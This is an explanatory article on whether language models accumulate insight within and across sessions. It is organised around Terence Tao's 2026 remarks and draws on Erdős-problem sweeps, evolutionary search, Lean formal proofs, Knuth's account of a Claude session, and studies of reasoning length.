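# Whether language models accumulate insight across sessions

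## The claim that language models do not build on earlier sessions

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that large language models do not build on their own partial progress when they work on a hard problem. He also said that a model started afresh keeps nothing from its previous session. A large language model, such as Gemini or Claude, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By early 2026 mathematicians were using these models to look for proofs. Tao, who holds a Fields Medal, was answering a question on the spot during a long conversation about the history of science and the prospects of AI, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Terence Tao*.

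Patel had asked Tao to explain the difference between artificial cleverness and artificial intelligence. In a Mastodon post in December 2025, Tao had defined "general cleverness" as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. Those means might amount to chance or brute computation and still succeed often enough to be useful, particularly when strict checking filters out the bad attempts. To show Patel what was missing, Tao described two mathematicians working together on a problem that neither knows how to solve. One has a promising idea, and they turn it into a rough strategy and test it. It fails, and they use the failure to decide what to change before they test again. After enough rounds they have mapped what works and what doesn't, and they can see a way forward that neither of them had at the start.

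He illustrated the contrast with an image from earlier in the interview, in which mathematics is a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high and some a mile. Mathematicians normally light candles, draw maps, leave markers and look for a ledge partway up. AI tools are more like machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person. They sometimes jump in the wrong direction or crash, but they have reached the tops of low walls that nobody had climbed. (The walls he had in mind were the problems left by Paul Erdős, and he put a tool's chance of solving any one of them at perhaps 1% or 2%.) The machines cannot jump a little way, catch a handhold, stay there, pull other people up and jump again from that point.

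Patel then asked whether a model understands mathematics better after solving a problem, or after working on one without solving it. Tao said that it does not: "You run a new session and it's forgotten what it just did." He added that the model is no better equipped for related problems either, though the work might become 0.001% of the training data for the next generation of models.

### Two claims in one answer

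The claim that language models do not build on earlier sessions is separate from the claim that they do not learn from failed attempts within a session. Either could be true without the other, so evidence against one does not refute the other. A model might develop an idea skillfully for ten hours and lose all of it when the session ends. A system might also keep a complete record of its failed attempts but ignore it when making the next one.

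They also rest on different grounds. The claim that models fail to build on partial progress is an observation by Tao, an expert user, and he hedged it. He said AI tools can mimic the process "a little bit", but cumulative work is "still not quite there yet". The claim is hard to check because, as Tao himself noted, nobody has a way to score partial progress as they can score a solved problem. A model that gets halfway to a solution and a model that gets nowhere may both be recorded as failures.

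The claim about new sessions is closer to a description of how the software works, and the companies that sell it agree. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the developer of Claude, as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". In Tao's version, the record of the work is lost and the model has also gained no skill. A saved file can make up for the lost record but not for the lack of new skill.

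### What a session starts with

Training a language model sets the numbers inside it, called weights, which normally stay fixed while people use the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) represents the model as a function, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability of each possible continuation $y$ of a text $x$, with $\theta$ standing for the weights. These probabilities depend only on the text and the weights. If the weights are the same on Tuesday as on Monday, and Tuesday's text contains no trace of Monday's work, Monday's work cannot affect the result. The output may still differ, because the software usually draws the continuation at random from those probabilities. A second attempt can therefore succeed where the first failed without having built on it.

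The text $x$ includes the instructions, any documents, and the model's own earlier output in the same run. Its maximum length, the context window, is measured in tokens, which are fragments of roughly four characters. The *Guide* gives a limit of 128,000 tokens, or about half a million characters, for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A long attempt at a proof can fill that window with calculations and false starts.

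A session is one continuous run of a model, which starts with only its weights and the text it receives. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) explains that when the session ends, its observations, tool outputs and intermediate reasoning disappear unless something outside the model has saved them. Calling this "forgetting" is slightly misleading, because the word implies that the model once held the information in memory, and it was never stored in the weights.

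The software around the model is its harness. It starts the sessions, passes the model's requests to tools such as a calculator or a proof checker, and decides what the model reads. Two people can use identical weights and see quite different continuity, because one is typing into an empty chat window and the other has a harness that loads last week's files. The harness also matters within a session. When the context window fills up, a common remedy is compaction, in which the model writes a summary and the harness removes the original text. The engineers who wrote Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warn that irreversible choices of this kind can cause failures, since it is hard to know which details later steps will need. So a model can lose the reason why an approach failed while it is still working on the problem. (The same engineers use "session" for the saved log of a run. Tao plainly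 meant the run itself.)

### Three routes into a later session

Since only the text and the weights affect what a model produces, earlier work can reach a later session in few ways. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of whether AI systems improve with experience, has a compact formula for them:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights at stage $n$, $s_n$ is whatever the harness has stored outside them, $e_n$ is the new experience, and $U_n$ is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In most current systems the weights do not change between sessions, so the left side becomes $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$ and any learning is in the stored material.

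Stored notes are text or code that a system saves in one session and reads in another, such as a list of lemmas, a working program, or a warning that some method fails. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which the notes are ordinary files. Several agents (models whose harness lets them act through tools) can share these files, and a developer can export them or roll them back to an earlier version. Because the notes are stored outside the weights, a different model can use them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studied agents with fixed weights and found that their accumulated notes remained useful when passed from one model to another, in both directions. Tao's "it" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean the model alone or the model together with its files. The model may have no new skills while the combination does better than before, so whether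 "the AI" has learned depends on which of the two is meant.

People can also carry results from one session to the next. Tao told Patel that some Erdős problems had been solved through a continuing conversation among many people and many AI tools. Someone would get a possible strategy from a model, and someone else would use another tool to criticise it, rewrite it or produce numerical data. The work accumulated, but it was people who chose what to bring to the next session. Judging whether a model built on its own earlier results therefore requires knowing how much of that choosing a person did.

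People rely on notes too. Tao said that when he was younger, he would learn a clever trick, resolve to remember it, and find six months later that he could not reconstruct the argument. His blog is partly a remedy for this. Models and mathematicians therefore both need written records. The sharper difference is in what a mathematician retains after forgetting the details. Elsewhere in the interview, Tao said that working on problems trains people to have a good idea of what is true, what is provable and what will be difficult.

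Further training is the only one of these routes that changes the weights. A developer collects the output of earlier sessions, trains a model on it, and releases the result. Tao allowed for this with his 0.001%, which was an offhand guess. This route is slow, and it mixes one session's discoveries with an enormous amount of other text. Whether models should instead learn continually, updating their weights as they work, is a separate debate.

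### Facts, progress and skill

The information carried by these routes also varies, though people often call all of it "memory". The simplest kind is facts and preferences, such as a user's name, the notation she likes, or a deadline she mentioned in May. The sample memory store in Anthropic's *Using agent memory* is labeled "User preferences and project context". A well-known test of such recall, LoCoMo, uses 50 long conversations between people, averaging about 19 sessions each. Its questions cover personal details, preferences and past events, according to *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025). The answers are recalled literally from the conversation, as *Beyond Recall* (2026) notes, and a system can score well by finding the right sentence.

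Another kind of thing to carry between sessions is progress on a particular problem, such as a lemma, a reduction to an easier problem, or a failed approach and the reason it failed. This is the handhold in Tao's analogy. It can save weeks of work on that problem even if it is useless for any other.

A model might also carry over skill that helps with new problems. Tao was denying that models do this when he said that a model gains nothing to build on for related problems. A good recall score is little evidence of such skill, and *Continual Learning Exam* criticizes tests like LoCoMo for not measuring whether retained knowledge improves later work.

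*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) shows that a system can benefit from stored examples without getting better at working out new rules. In each puzzle, the solver has to work out a hidden rule that turns one grid into another. It can request up to eight worked examples per puzzle and submit answers. Each example and each wrong answer adds one unit to its penalty, and a puzzle it never solves adds sixteen. One of the systems tested saved every worked example it had requested and reread them without penalty whenever a puzzle with the same rule came back. Running on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, it had a 37% lower penalty on new puzzles with familiar rules than the same system without storage. On 100 puzzles with unfamiliar rules, storage did not reduce the penalty, even though the harness had saved and returned the examples as intended.

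Storing solutions instead of examples did not change this. Another system from Lenton and colleagues stored a working program for each rule, which is a clear case of progress on a particular problem. With the same small model, it saved 65% on familiar rules and 3% on new ones, and the margin of error around the 3% includes zero. The test could detect a gain in skill, since the same model saved 29% on new rules after they trained its weights to imitate a stronger model. These figures come from grid puzzles and may not transfer to research mathematics, where a lemma from one problem quite often helps with related ones, but familiar and unfamiliar problems still need to be tested separately there.

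### The models Tao was describing

Patel asked about Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5, and Tao was speaking of the models of early 2026. A month after the interview, he was still describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). But by September, Tao had joined 24 other Fields Medallists in declaring, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), that models could now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that when leading mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on October 29th to discuss the future of their field, there was excitement at that progress, but many criticised the AI companies for keeping the details of new results to themselves.

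Harnesses have changed as well, and a limitation of one model can disappear in the next. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so they added resets to the harness to compensate. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, which made the resets unnecessary. Tao's observation about partial progress could become outdated in the same way.

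Tao's claim that language models do not build on earlier sessions is not out of date merely because models now solve harder problems. He expected that they would, and told Patel that after the next big advance they would try the remaining problems again and solve a few more. They could do this without building on their earlier attempts. A memory feature does not show that models carry anything useful from one session to the next, and in October 2026 *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still started from the premise that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Later work would count against Tao's claim if it went better because of what earlier work found, and better than the same number of fresh attempts would have gone.

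## Repeated attempts compared with building on partial results

Repetition alone can solve hard problems. Suppose a model has probability $p$ of solving a particular problem in one fresh session, and no session uses anything that another one found. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

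With $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The last attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first, because the system learns nothing between attempts. The overall success rate would rise with more sessions even if the system forgot everything, so the rise alone is not evidence of accumulation. The formula also assumes that someone can identify one correct proof among hundreds of wrong ones.

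### Average success rates

The formula holds for one problem with one value of $p$, but it overestimates the share solved by repeated attempts when $p$ is an average over problems of unequal difficulty. Suppose a model always solves 10 of 1,000 problems and never solves the other 990. One attempt at each gives a success rate of 1%. Making 100 attempts at each would still solve only those 10, whereas it would solve about 634 if every problem had a 1% chance. Most real collections of problems lie between these two cases. In general, when the problems' success probabilities average $\bar p$, the expected share solved after $k$ attempts at each is at most $1-(1-\bar p)^k$, and for $k > 1$ it equals that figure only if all the problems are equally hard for the model.

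Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an evaluation on 48 research-level problems, provides a small real example. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2025, solved six problems in each of two runs. At that 12.5% rate, the formula gives a 23% chance of solving a problem in at least one of two runs, or about 11 problems. GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems across the two runs, because it solved four of them both times.

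Tao told Patel that in systematic studies an AI tool has a success rate of "maybe 1% or 2%" on any given Erdős problem. A sweep that tries each problem once measures only the share of problems solved, not the value of $p$ for each problem. If $p$ were 1% or 2% for every problem, a few hundred attempts at each would solve nearly all of them. Other things Tao said in the interview count against a uniform 1%. He knew of three attempts to run the best models on every open problem, and none had produced a new solution by AI alone. He put the number of problems still open at about 600. If each had had a 1% chance, a single sweep would have solved six on average, and only about one sweep in 400 would have solved none. Three sweeps without a solution suggest that models had already solved most of the problems within their reach, and that $p$ was close to zero on the rest. This fits Tao's remark that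 almost all of the 50 or so problems AI had helped to solve had practically no literature, so few people had ever tried them seriously.

### How the Erdős sweeps stand

The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems on a website in 2023, which gave AI developers a ready-made list to work on. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures the site listed as open and published the results in January 2026. The team solved four (0.6%) and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proofs, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

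Other people have also overlooked earlier solutions. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that a model had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user of the site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

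In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported solving nine of 353 open problems (2.5%) at a few hundred dollars per problem (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*). Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. But the nine statements span seven problems, and only four of those are unambiguously settled, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

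Adamczewski and Bloom also ran their own controlled sweep. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that, at that rate, a solution costs about $10,000. This is again an average over the list, so someone who spent $10,000 on one conjecture chosen in advance might well get nothing.

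They then gave Astra further attempts, less systematically and often with more money. The results show how unevenly success can fall across problems:

| Conjecture | Attempts | Resolved | Cost of each resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 | 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 | 4 | $154 to $249 |
| #1 | 4 | 2 | $405 and $1,384 |
| #548 | 3 | 1 | $363 |
| #571 | 3 | 1 | $617 |
| 56 others | 172 | 0 | none |

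Of 192 attempts, 14 (7%) succeeded. If every attempt had the same 7% chance of success, about three attempts at each of the 61 conjectures would have resolved roughly 12 of them, but Astra resolved five. The 7% rate is only approximate because the number of attempts and the budgets varied, but no plausible correction would make the conjectures appear equally hard.

The 172 failures do not prove that $p$ is zero for the other 56 conjectures. A model with a 30% chance of solving a conjecture would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time. #548 and #571 were each solved in only one of three attempts, so an experiment with fewer attempts could have missed both.

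The separate attempts also duplicated one another's work. From a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the two disproofs of #1, which cost $405 and $1,384, use essentially the same argument. The six disproofs of #74 contain only three distinct arguments.

The plateau that Tao described in March is over. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the 68 conjectures, listed 17 as solved by October 29th, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Willems (2026), in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 576 of the 1,221 problems in Bloom's whole collection as resolved on October 17th, although the database can lag behind new proofs.

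A better model can produce gains like these without building on earlier attempts. Four models failed on #74 in one attempt each, and Astra then solved it six times out of six. Without a count of OpenAI's failures, it is hard to say how much its other results owe to better models and how much to many attempts. When the company announced ten results by Astra in August, its researcher Noam Brown mentioned failures on other major problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* quotes him as adding that "we didn't spend a lot on each problem", which is not enough information to estimate $p$.

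### A problem in five stages

A system that builds on partial results can need far fewer attempts than one that starts over each time. Suppose a solution has five stages that must come in order, and one attempt finds any given stage with probability 0.2. A system that retains nothing must find all five in a single attempt, which has probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$, so it needs $1/0.00032 = 3{,}125$ attempts on average. A system that keeps each finished stage and spends every attempt on the next one needs five attempts per stage on average, or 25 in total. After 25 attempts, this system has a 58% chance of having finished, compared with 0.8% for the system that retains nothing.

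A system that keeps its partial results also keeps the mistakes in them. Suppose each stage it keeps has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and nobody notices the errors. A chain of five stages is then entirely correct with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. With 20 stages, the probability is 12%. An early error also wastes all the later work that depends on it.

These errors do less damage the earlier they are caught. If a reliable check at the end sends the system back to the beginning after every unsound chain, the average rises from 25 attempts to 42, still far below 3,125. If a check catches each wrong stage as it arrives, an attempt yields a sound stage with probability 0.18, and the average is about 28. The difference grows with the length of the chain. A chain of 20 stages takes about 820 attempts with only a final check and 111 with a check at every stage, so a long project needs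 checks on its intermediate results. With no check at all, the system cannot tell a sound chain from an unsound one, and more attempts don't help.

This example favours accumulation in several ways. It assumes that the system knows what the stages are and can recognise when it has finished one, but in research, working out the stages is often a large part of the job. It also assumes that the five stages lie on a route to a solution. A correct lemma on a dead-end route can keep the system working on that route when a fresh attempt might have tried another. The example further assumes that the tries are independent, the probability is always 0.2, errors occur at random, and storing and rereading results uses no resources. If one stage needs an idea that the model never produces, neither system finishes.

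The example is too pessimistic in one respect. In it, the system learns nothing from a failed try, so the next try still has a 0.2 chance of success. Tao's two mathematicians, by contrast, used each failure to decide what to change.

*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) comp​ares one long attempt with repeated fresh ones on five open Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its harness keeps a model working on a Lean proof until a checker accepts it or the money runs out. After each rejection, a model summarizes the verified progress, the lessons from failed attempts and the names of useful lemmas. Work then continues from the same file with that summary. A single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time at a mean cost of $138. Reaching the same rate with three fresh attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repeated fresh attempts had a higher success rate than a single long one.

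That advantage is real but far smaller than 3,125 against 25, probably in large part because the comparison covered only problems that every system in it had solved at least once. A fresh attempt therefore always had a non-negligible chance of success. All sixteen h1 attempts on a sixth problem, number 125, ended when Lean timed out, although the full AlphaProof Nexus system had solved it. The summaries also had a modest effect on easier problems. On 672 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, h1 with a cheaper model solved 554 without them and 598 with them.

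### Evolutionary search

Some systems accumulate results while the model inside them retains nothing. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes as a language model combined with an evolutionary search and an automatic evaluator. AlphaEvolve, its successor, applies the same approach more widely. In outline, the procedure is:

1. A person writes the evaluator, a program that gives any candidate solution a score, and supplies a simple candidate to start from.
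2. The harness takes a few high-scoring candidates from its store and puts them into a prompt that asks for a better one.
3. The model writes a new candidate, often by changing one of these or combining two.
4. The evaluator runs the candidate and scores it.
5. The harness throws away candidates that don't work, stores promising ones with their scores, and goes back to step 2.

The candidates are usually programs that construct a mathematical object, rather than the object itself. One of FunSearch's targets was the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose in a certain finite space with no three on a line. The evaluator can run the program, check the points and count them. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how FunSearch found programs whose cap sets beat the best known bounds.

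Each request to the model starts a new session, so even at the ten-thousandth generation the model has only the few candidates in its prompt. The stored candidates may improve, but the model gains no skill. A new problem needs a new evaluator and a new starting candidate. A list of high scores also doesn't show why anything failed, so the model may propose the same bad change many times.

Tao has used such a system himself, applying AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory with Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Adam Zsolt Wagner. According to Wang and colleagues, it rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several, including new bounds for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem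 from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. These results show that the method works on a broad range of problems, at least where a program can score the answer. They don't show how much storing candidates helped, which would take a comparison with the same number of requests and no stored candidates.

Selection by score also tends to discard ideas that lower the score before they raise it. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping a varied population of candidates, but they cannot remove it.

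The full version of AlphaProof Nexus applies evolutionary search to proof sketches, which language models rate because a sketch has no natural score. Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a basic agent that alternates between writing a proof and checking it in Lean. They found that it could repeat all the Erdős successes but cost more on the hardest problems. Moalla and colleagues report that on the five problems in the h1 comparison, three attempts by the basic agent succeeded about as often as the full system (75.4% against 76%) and cost $191 per success instead of $317. Evolution seems to lower the cost per success when independent attempts rarely succeed and raise it when they often do.

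### Scoring an unfinished proof

A cap set is better if it has more points, and a program can count them. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark around problems of this kind, which are hard to solve but easy to check. Solving one means finding an exact formula for a number already known to many decimal places, a construction that beats a record, or an object with certain properties that nobody has yet found. But most open problems require a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, so they do not fit this format.

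There is no obvious way to score a partial proof, because its steps are rarely equally hard. Tao told Patel that in the papers that reach top journals, existing methods can usually handle about 80% of the problem, and the remaining 20% requires a new technique. An attempt that completes the easy 80% may be no closer to a solution than many earlier attempts.

Partial progress can look like a step backwards. Tao's example was Copernicus's model of the planets, which was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, because astronomers had been adjusting Ptolemy's for more than a thousand years. An evaluator that scored predictions would have rejected Copernicus's model. His approach became the more accurate one only after Kepler's work.

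Benchmarks usually avoid the difficulty by giving no partial credit. In the sweep of 68 conjectures, a model had to prove or disprove each one completely. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that showing a conjecture implies a famous open problem would score zero, even though mathematicians would often consider that the last word on it. An attempt that found four of the five lemmas it needed would also score zero.

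Automated provers need a way to rank unfinished work, so they use estimates. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains how AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind prover, does this. When a step splits a proof into several subgoals, the search estimates how difficult each one is and works first on the one that looks hardest, because the proof is not complete until its longest branch is. These estimates come from training and are likely to be least reliable on problems that need something new.

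Another substitute is to have models check models. Liam Price, an amateur who worked with Barreto, asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh instance criticise it, and repeats this until the argument looks workable. Quanta Magazine reports that Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the final result, so he and Barreto look for mathematicians who can. Their collaboration has produced real theorems. But Bloom also sees people posting papers of 100 to 200 pages that a model has written and checked and that no human has read. Anyone who builds on one of those papers has the same problem as the system that keeps stages with an unknown error rate.

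Formal proof removes much of this risk. Lean can verify a single lemma as well as a whole theorem, and a later session can then use the lemma without rereading its proof. Lean also accepts a marked placeholder for a missing proof, so a system can check that a theorem would follow from certain lemmas before it has proved them. A strict final check rejects any proof that still contains a placeholder.

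*LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated results on an Erdős–Graham problem into Lean, working from a plan of intermediate lemmas. One estimate in the plan was false as written, because in some cases it reduced to the claim that $1 \le 0$. The agents corrected it and completed the four target theorems in 19 rounds. They also found a gap in the published proof. In the terms of the five-stage example, Lean caught wrong stages before the system could build the rest of the proof on them.

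However, a certificate covers only the formal statement, which may differ from the intended one. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on a public collection of formal conjectures, it produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have known to be true for two decades. The person who wrote the Lean version had left out a hypothesis, so the disproof was valid for that version but not for the actual conjecture.

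Translating an argument into Lean can also be the hardest part of the work. A model may have a correct argument that relies on standard results missing from Lean's library, and proving those results again may take more work than the argument did. Such an attempt counts as a failure. Failed approaches are even harder to record formally. Lean can certify a counterexample to a proposed lemma, but the knowledge that a method gives too weak a bound, and that a variation might fix it, seldom takes the form of a theorem. A system has to pass on that kind of knowledge in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check.

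Lean also can't show whether a true lemma is useful. A model can prove any number of correct statements without getting closer to a proof of the theorem. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key lemmas should be than to prove them. A mathematician or a model still has to judge which lemmas to look for and which to keep.

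## Developing an idea within one session

A single session is the fairest test of Tao's claim that models do not build on partial progress, because the model does not have to carry anything over from an earlier session. A lemma from an early step is still in the context window a hundred steps later, unless compaction has replaced it with a summary.

The model may not use the lemma even when it is in the window. Before producing each new token, the model uses a mechanism called attention to score the earlier tokens for their relevance to the current position. Tokens with higher scores have more influence on what comes next, so a lemma with a low score has almost no effect on the next step. Mistakes and dead ends also stay in the window and can reduce the lemma's share of attention.

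### Knuth's problem in 31 explorations

In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes one session in unusual detail. The problem concerns the $m^3$ points whose coordinates $i$, $j$ and $k$ each run from 0 to $m-1$. Three arrows leave every point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, with $m-1$ wrapping round to 0. The task is to find a general rule, for all $m > 2$, that divides the arrows into three closed routes, each visiting every point exactly once. Knuth had solved $m = 3$, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions for each $m$ from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

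Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, which could write and run programs. He told it to record the result of every program in a file before starting the next one. The main steps show what each exploration passed on:

| Exploration | What Claude found | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The task amounts to ordering the three directions at every point, but simple formulas for the order fail | Exploration 2 tried a brute-force search over the orders, which was too slow |
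| 3 | A snaking route solves part of the two-dimensional version | Explorations 4 and 21 used the same pattern |
| 15 | The points form layers according to $i+j+k$, and every arrow leads to the next layer | Explorations 18, 20, 21 and 31 worked with these layers |
| 20 | A randomised search solves a small case | Exploration 30 returned to this solution |
| 25 | Such searches solve single cases but give no general rule | Claude began looking for a rule directly |
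| 27 | Three rotated copies of one route almost work, clashing at only $3(m-1)$ points | Exploration 29 ruled the approach out |
| 30 | In the solution from exploration 20, the choice in each layer depends on one coordinate | Exploration 31 turned this into a general program |

About an hour into the session, the program from exploration 31 worked for $m = 3, 5, 7, 9$ and 11. Stappers tested it for every odd $m$ up to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for all odd $m$.

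This looks much like what Tao's two mathematicians do. Claude changed its method after the random searches failed, dropped an approach after finding out why it could not work, and got the answer by rereading its own result from ten explorations earlier. Tao's claim is too strong if it means that models never do this.

One success is weak evidence about how often language models develop an idea within a session. Knuth wrote the note because the session had gone well, and we can't tell from Claude's log how 31 fresh attempts would have fared. The problem also had many solutions. Knuth counted 760 rules of the same general form that work for every odd $m$, and Claude found one. A program could immediately check whether a candidate worked for a given $m$, but most partial proofs can't be checked this way.

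Stappers also helped keep the record. Every two or three programs, he had to remind Claude to document its progress, though he had emphatically told it to do so at the start. The hour was not strictly one session, because he had to restart Claude several times when it stopped on random errors, and each time some earlier search results were lost then or soon after.

The work stalled on even values of $m$. In exploration 24, Claude had reported solutions for $m = 4$, 6 and 8 but no way to generalise them. When Stappers asked it to continue after the odd case, it got stuck and eventually could no longer write and run its programs correctly. He stopped the search. In a later revision of the note, Knuth reports that Stappers gave Claude about four more hours on the even case. Claude built a partial construction similar to the odd one and used a search to repair the rest, then spent most of the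 last part of the run making that search faster. In exploration 25, it had recognised that searching would not produce a general rule. This time it kept searching, and its results improved after Stappers suggested a better solver.

Other people completed the even case with other models. Ho Boon Suan obtained a program for even $m \ge 8$ from an OpenAI coding model, then gave it to a newer OpenAI model and asked for a proof. The newer model produced a 14-page paper that, by his account, needed no editing. It built on an earlier result, but Ho had chosen and supplied that result.

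### Why longer reasoning can do worse

Knuth does not explain the breakdown on the even case. One possible cause is the length of the reasoning. *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* (Lei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines a pattern that several other groups had reported, in which accuracy on a problem of fixed difficulty rises and then falls as a model reasons for longer. On a set of programming problems, the average accuracy of three mid-sized models peaked at about 15,000 tokens. The peak comes later for harder problems.

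Lei and colleagues' explanation is that a model gradually loses access to its own best intermediate results. They tested this on 60 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Two models wrote solutions, and a stronger model marked five to seven key insights in each. The researchers then inserted blank filler between an insight and the answer, and measured the attention score from the answer back to the insight. When the filler increased the distance by 40%, the score fell by 19.2% in the small model Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in the larger Gemma-4-31B. A model converts these raw scores into attention weights in a later step, so the percentages do not show how much less it relied on the insights. The test also did not measure whether the answers became worse.

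A second test suggests that a model can make poor use of insights even when they are close to the answer. Lei and colleagues replaced the text of Qwen3-8B's reasoning and measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With the full reasoning, which averaged about 16,700 tokens, the probability was 0.512. With only the insights, which took up 236 tokens, it was 0.387, perhaps partly because one of the insights sometimes states the answer. Adding the insights after the full reasoning raised the probability from 0.512 to 0.545. But when the insights followed random tokens instead of the reasoning, it dropped to 0.127, even though they still came right before the answer. Random tokens are an extreme case, but a long session with many abandoned approaches also contains a lot of text that no longer helps.

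Lei and colleagues put their explanation into a formula for the accuracy of a chain of $N$ steps:

$$A(N) = p(N)^N \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Phi(i)$$

Here $p(N)$ is the chance of getting a step right when the earlier insights are fully accessible. It rises with the number of steps $N$, because dividing a problem into more steps makes each one easier. The factor $\Phi(i)$, between 0 and 1, represents access to earlier insights at step $i$. They assume that it declines towards zero as the chain grows. If the model keeps restating its insights at a short, fixed distance $d_0$ from the current position, $\Phi(d_0)$ replaces every $\Phi(i)$. They prove that this increases both the best chain length and the best accuracy.

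The proof assumes that access declines, so it cannot confirm that declining access causes the fall in accuracy. The formula has a peak even if $\Phi$ stays constant, because every extra step carries some risk of a mistake. Long attempts may also be a result of mistakes rather than their cause, since a model that goes wrong early may write more to recover. Lei and colleagues compared short and long attempts at the same problem, which controls for difficulty but does not rule out this explanation.

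Their remedy, Insight Replay, has the harness ask the model after a stretch of reasoning to write down its main conclusions, which it can correct or refine, and then carry on. The original reasoning stays in the context window. They tested this on six models and four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Three rounds of replay raised average accuracy from 62.11% to 63.75%, and accuracy did not fall for any combination of model and benchmark.

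Telling the models to keep checking their work raised the average by 0.61 points. Comparing this with three rounds of replay favors replay, which used 36% more tokens than ordinary reasoning, while the extra checking used only 12% more. A single round of replay is a closer match, since it used 14% more tokens, and it gained 0.90 points. At roughly equal length, restating the insights therefore added about 0.3 points more than extra checking did. The gains were also uneven, as one model went from 25.8% to 35.0% on programming problems, while another that already scored 88.5% on competition mathematics gained 0.1 points. Replay may help more on research problems, where models have more room to improve, but none of these benchmarks includes any.

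Stappers's reminders to update the progress file could have had a similar effect within the session, because each update made Claude restate its recent conclusions near the end of the text. The updates also preserved a record for later.

### Elaborating an answer or replacing it

How a model uses its earlier work also depends on the next instruction. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, had four models revise their own answers over 12 turns. They used 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, programming and hard competition mathematics. After the first turn, a model saw only its previous answer and a short instruction, not the original problem or any earlier versions. Each later turn was in effect a small session that began with the previous turn's output.

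In mathematics, when told to elaborate on each step, Claude Sonnet 4 had a correct answer at the last turn in 76% of cases, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in 74%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in 82%. When the models were asked for an alternative method, accuracy often stayed below 20%. With vaguer instructions, Llama ended at about 34% when told to improve the solution and 44% when told to make it better, but at no more than 16% when told to refine it.

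Llama's average over all the instructions rose from 6.9% at the first turn to 40.5% at the last. Extra attempts alone would not produce this rise, because each figure counts only the answer given at that turn.

The exact figures may be unreliable, however. An 8-billion-parameter model surprisingly finished ahead of Claude on problems rated above 7 out of 10 for difficulty. A Gemini model graded the answers after being given all 12 turns and the correct solution, and it may have scored long, detailed explanations too highly. A program that compared only the final answers would show whether it did.

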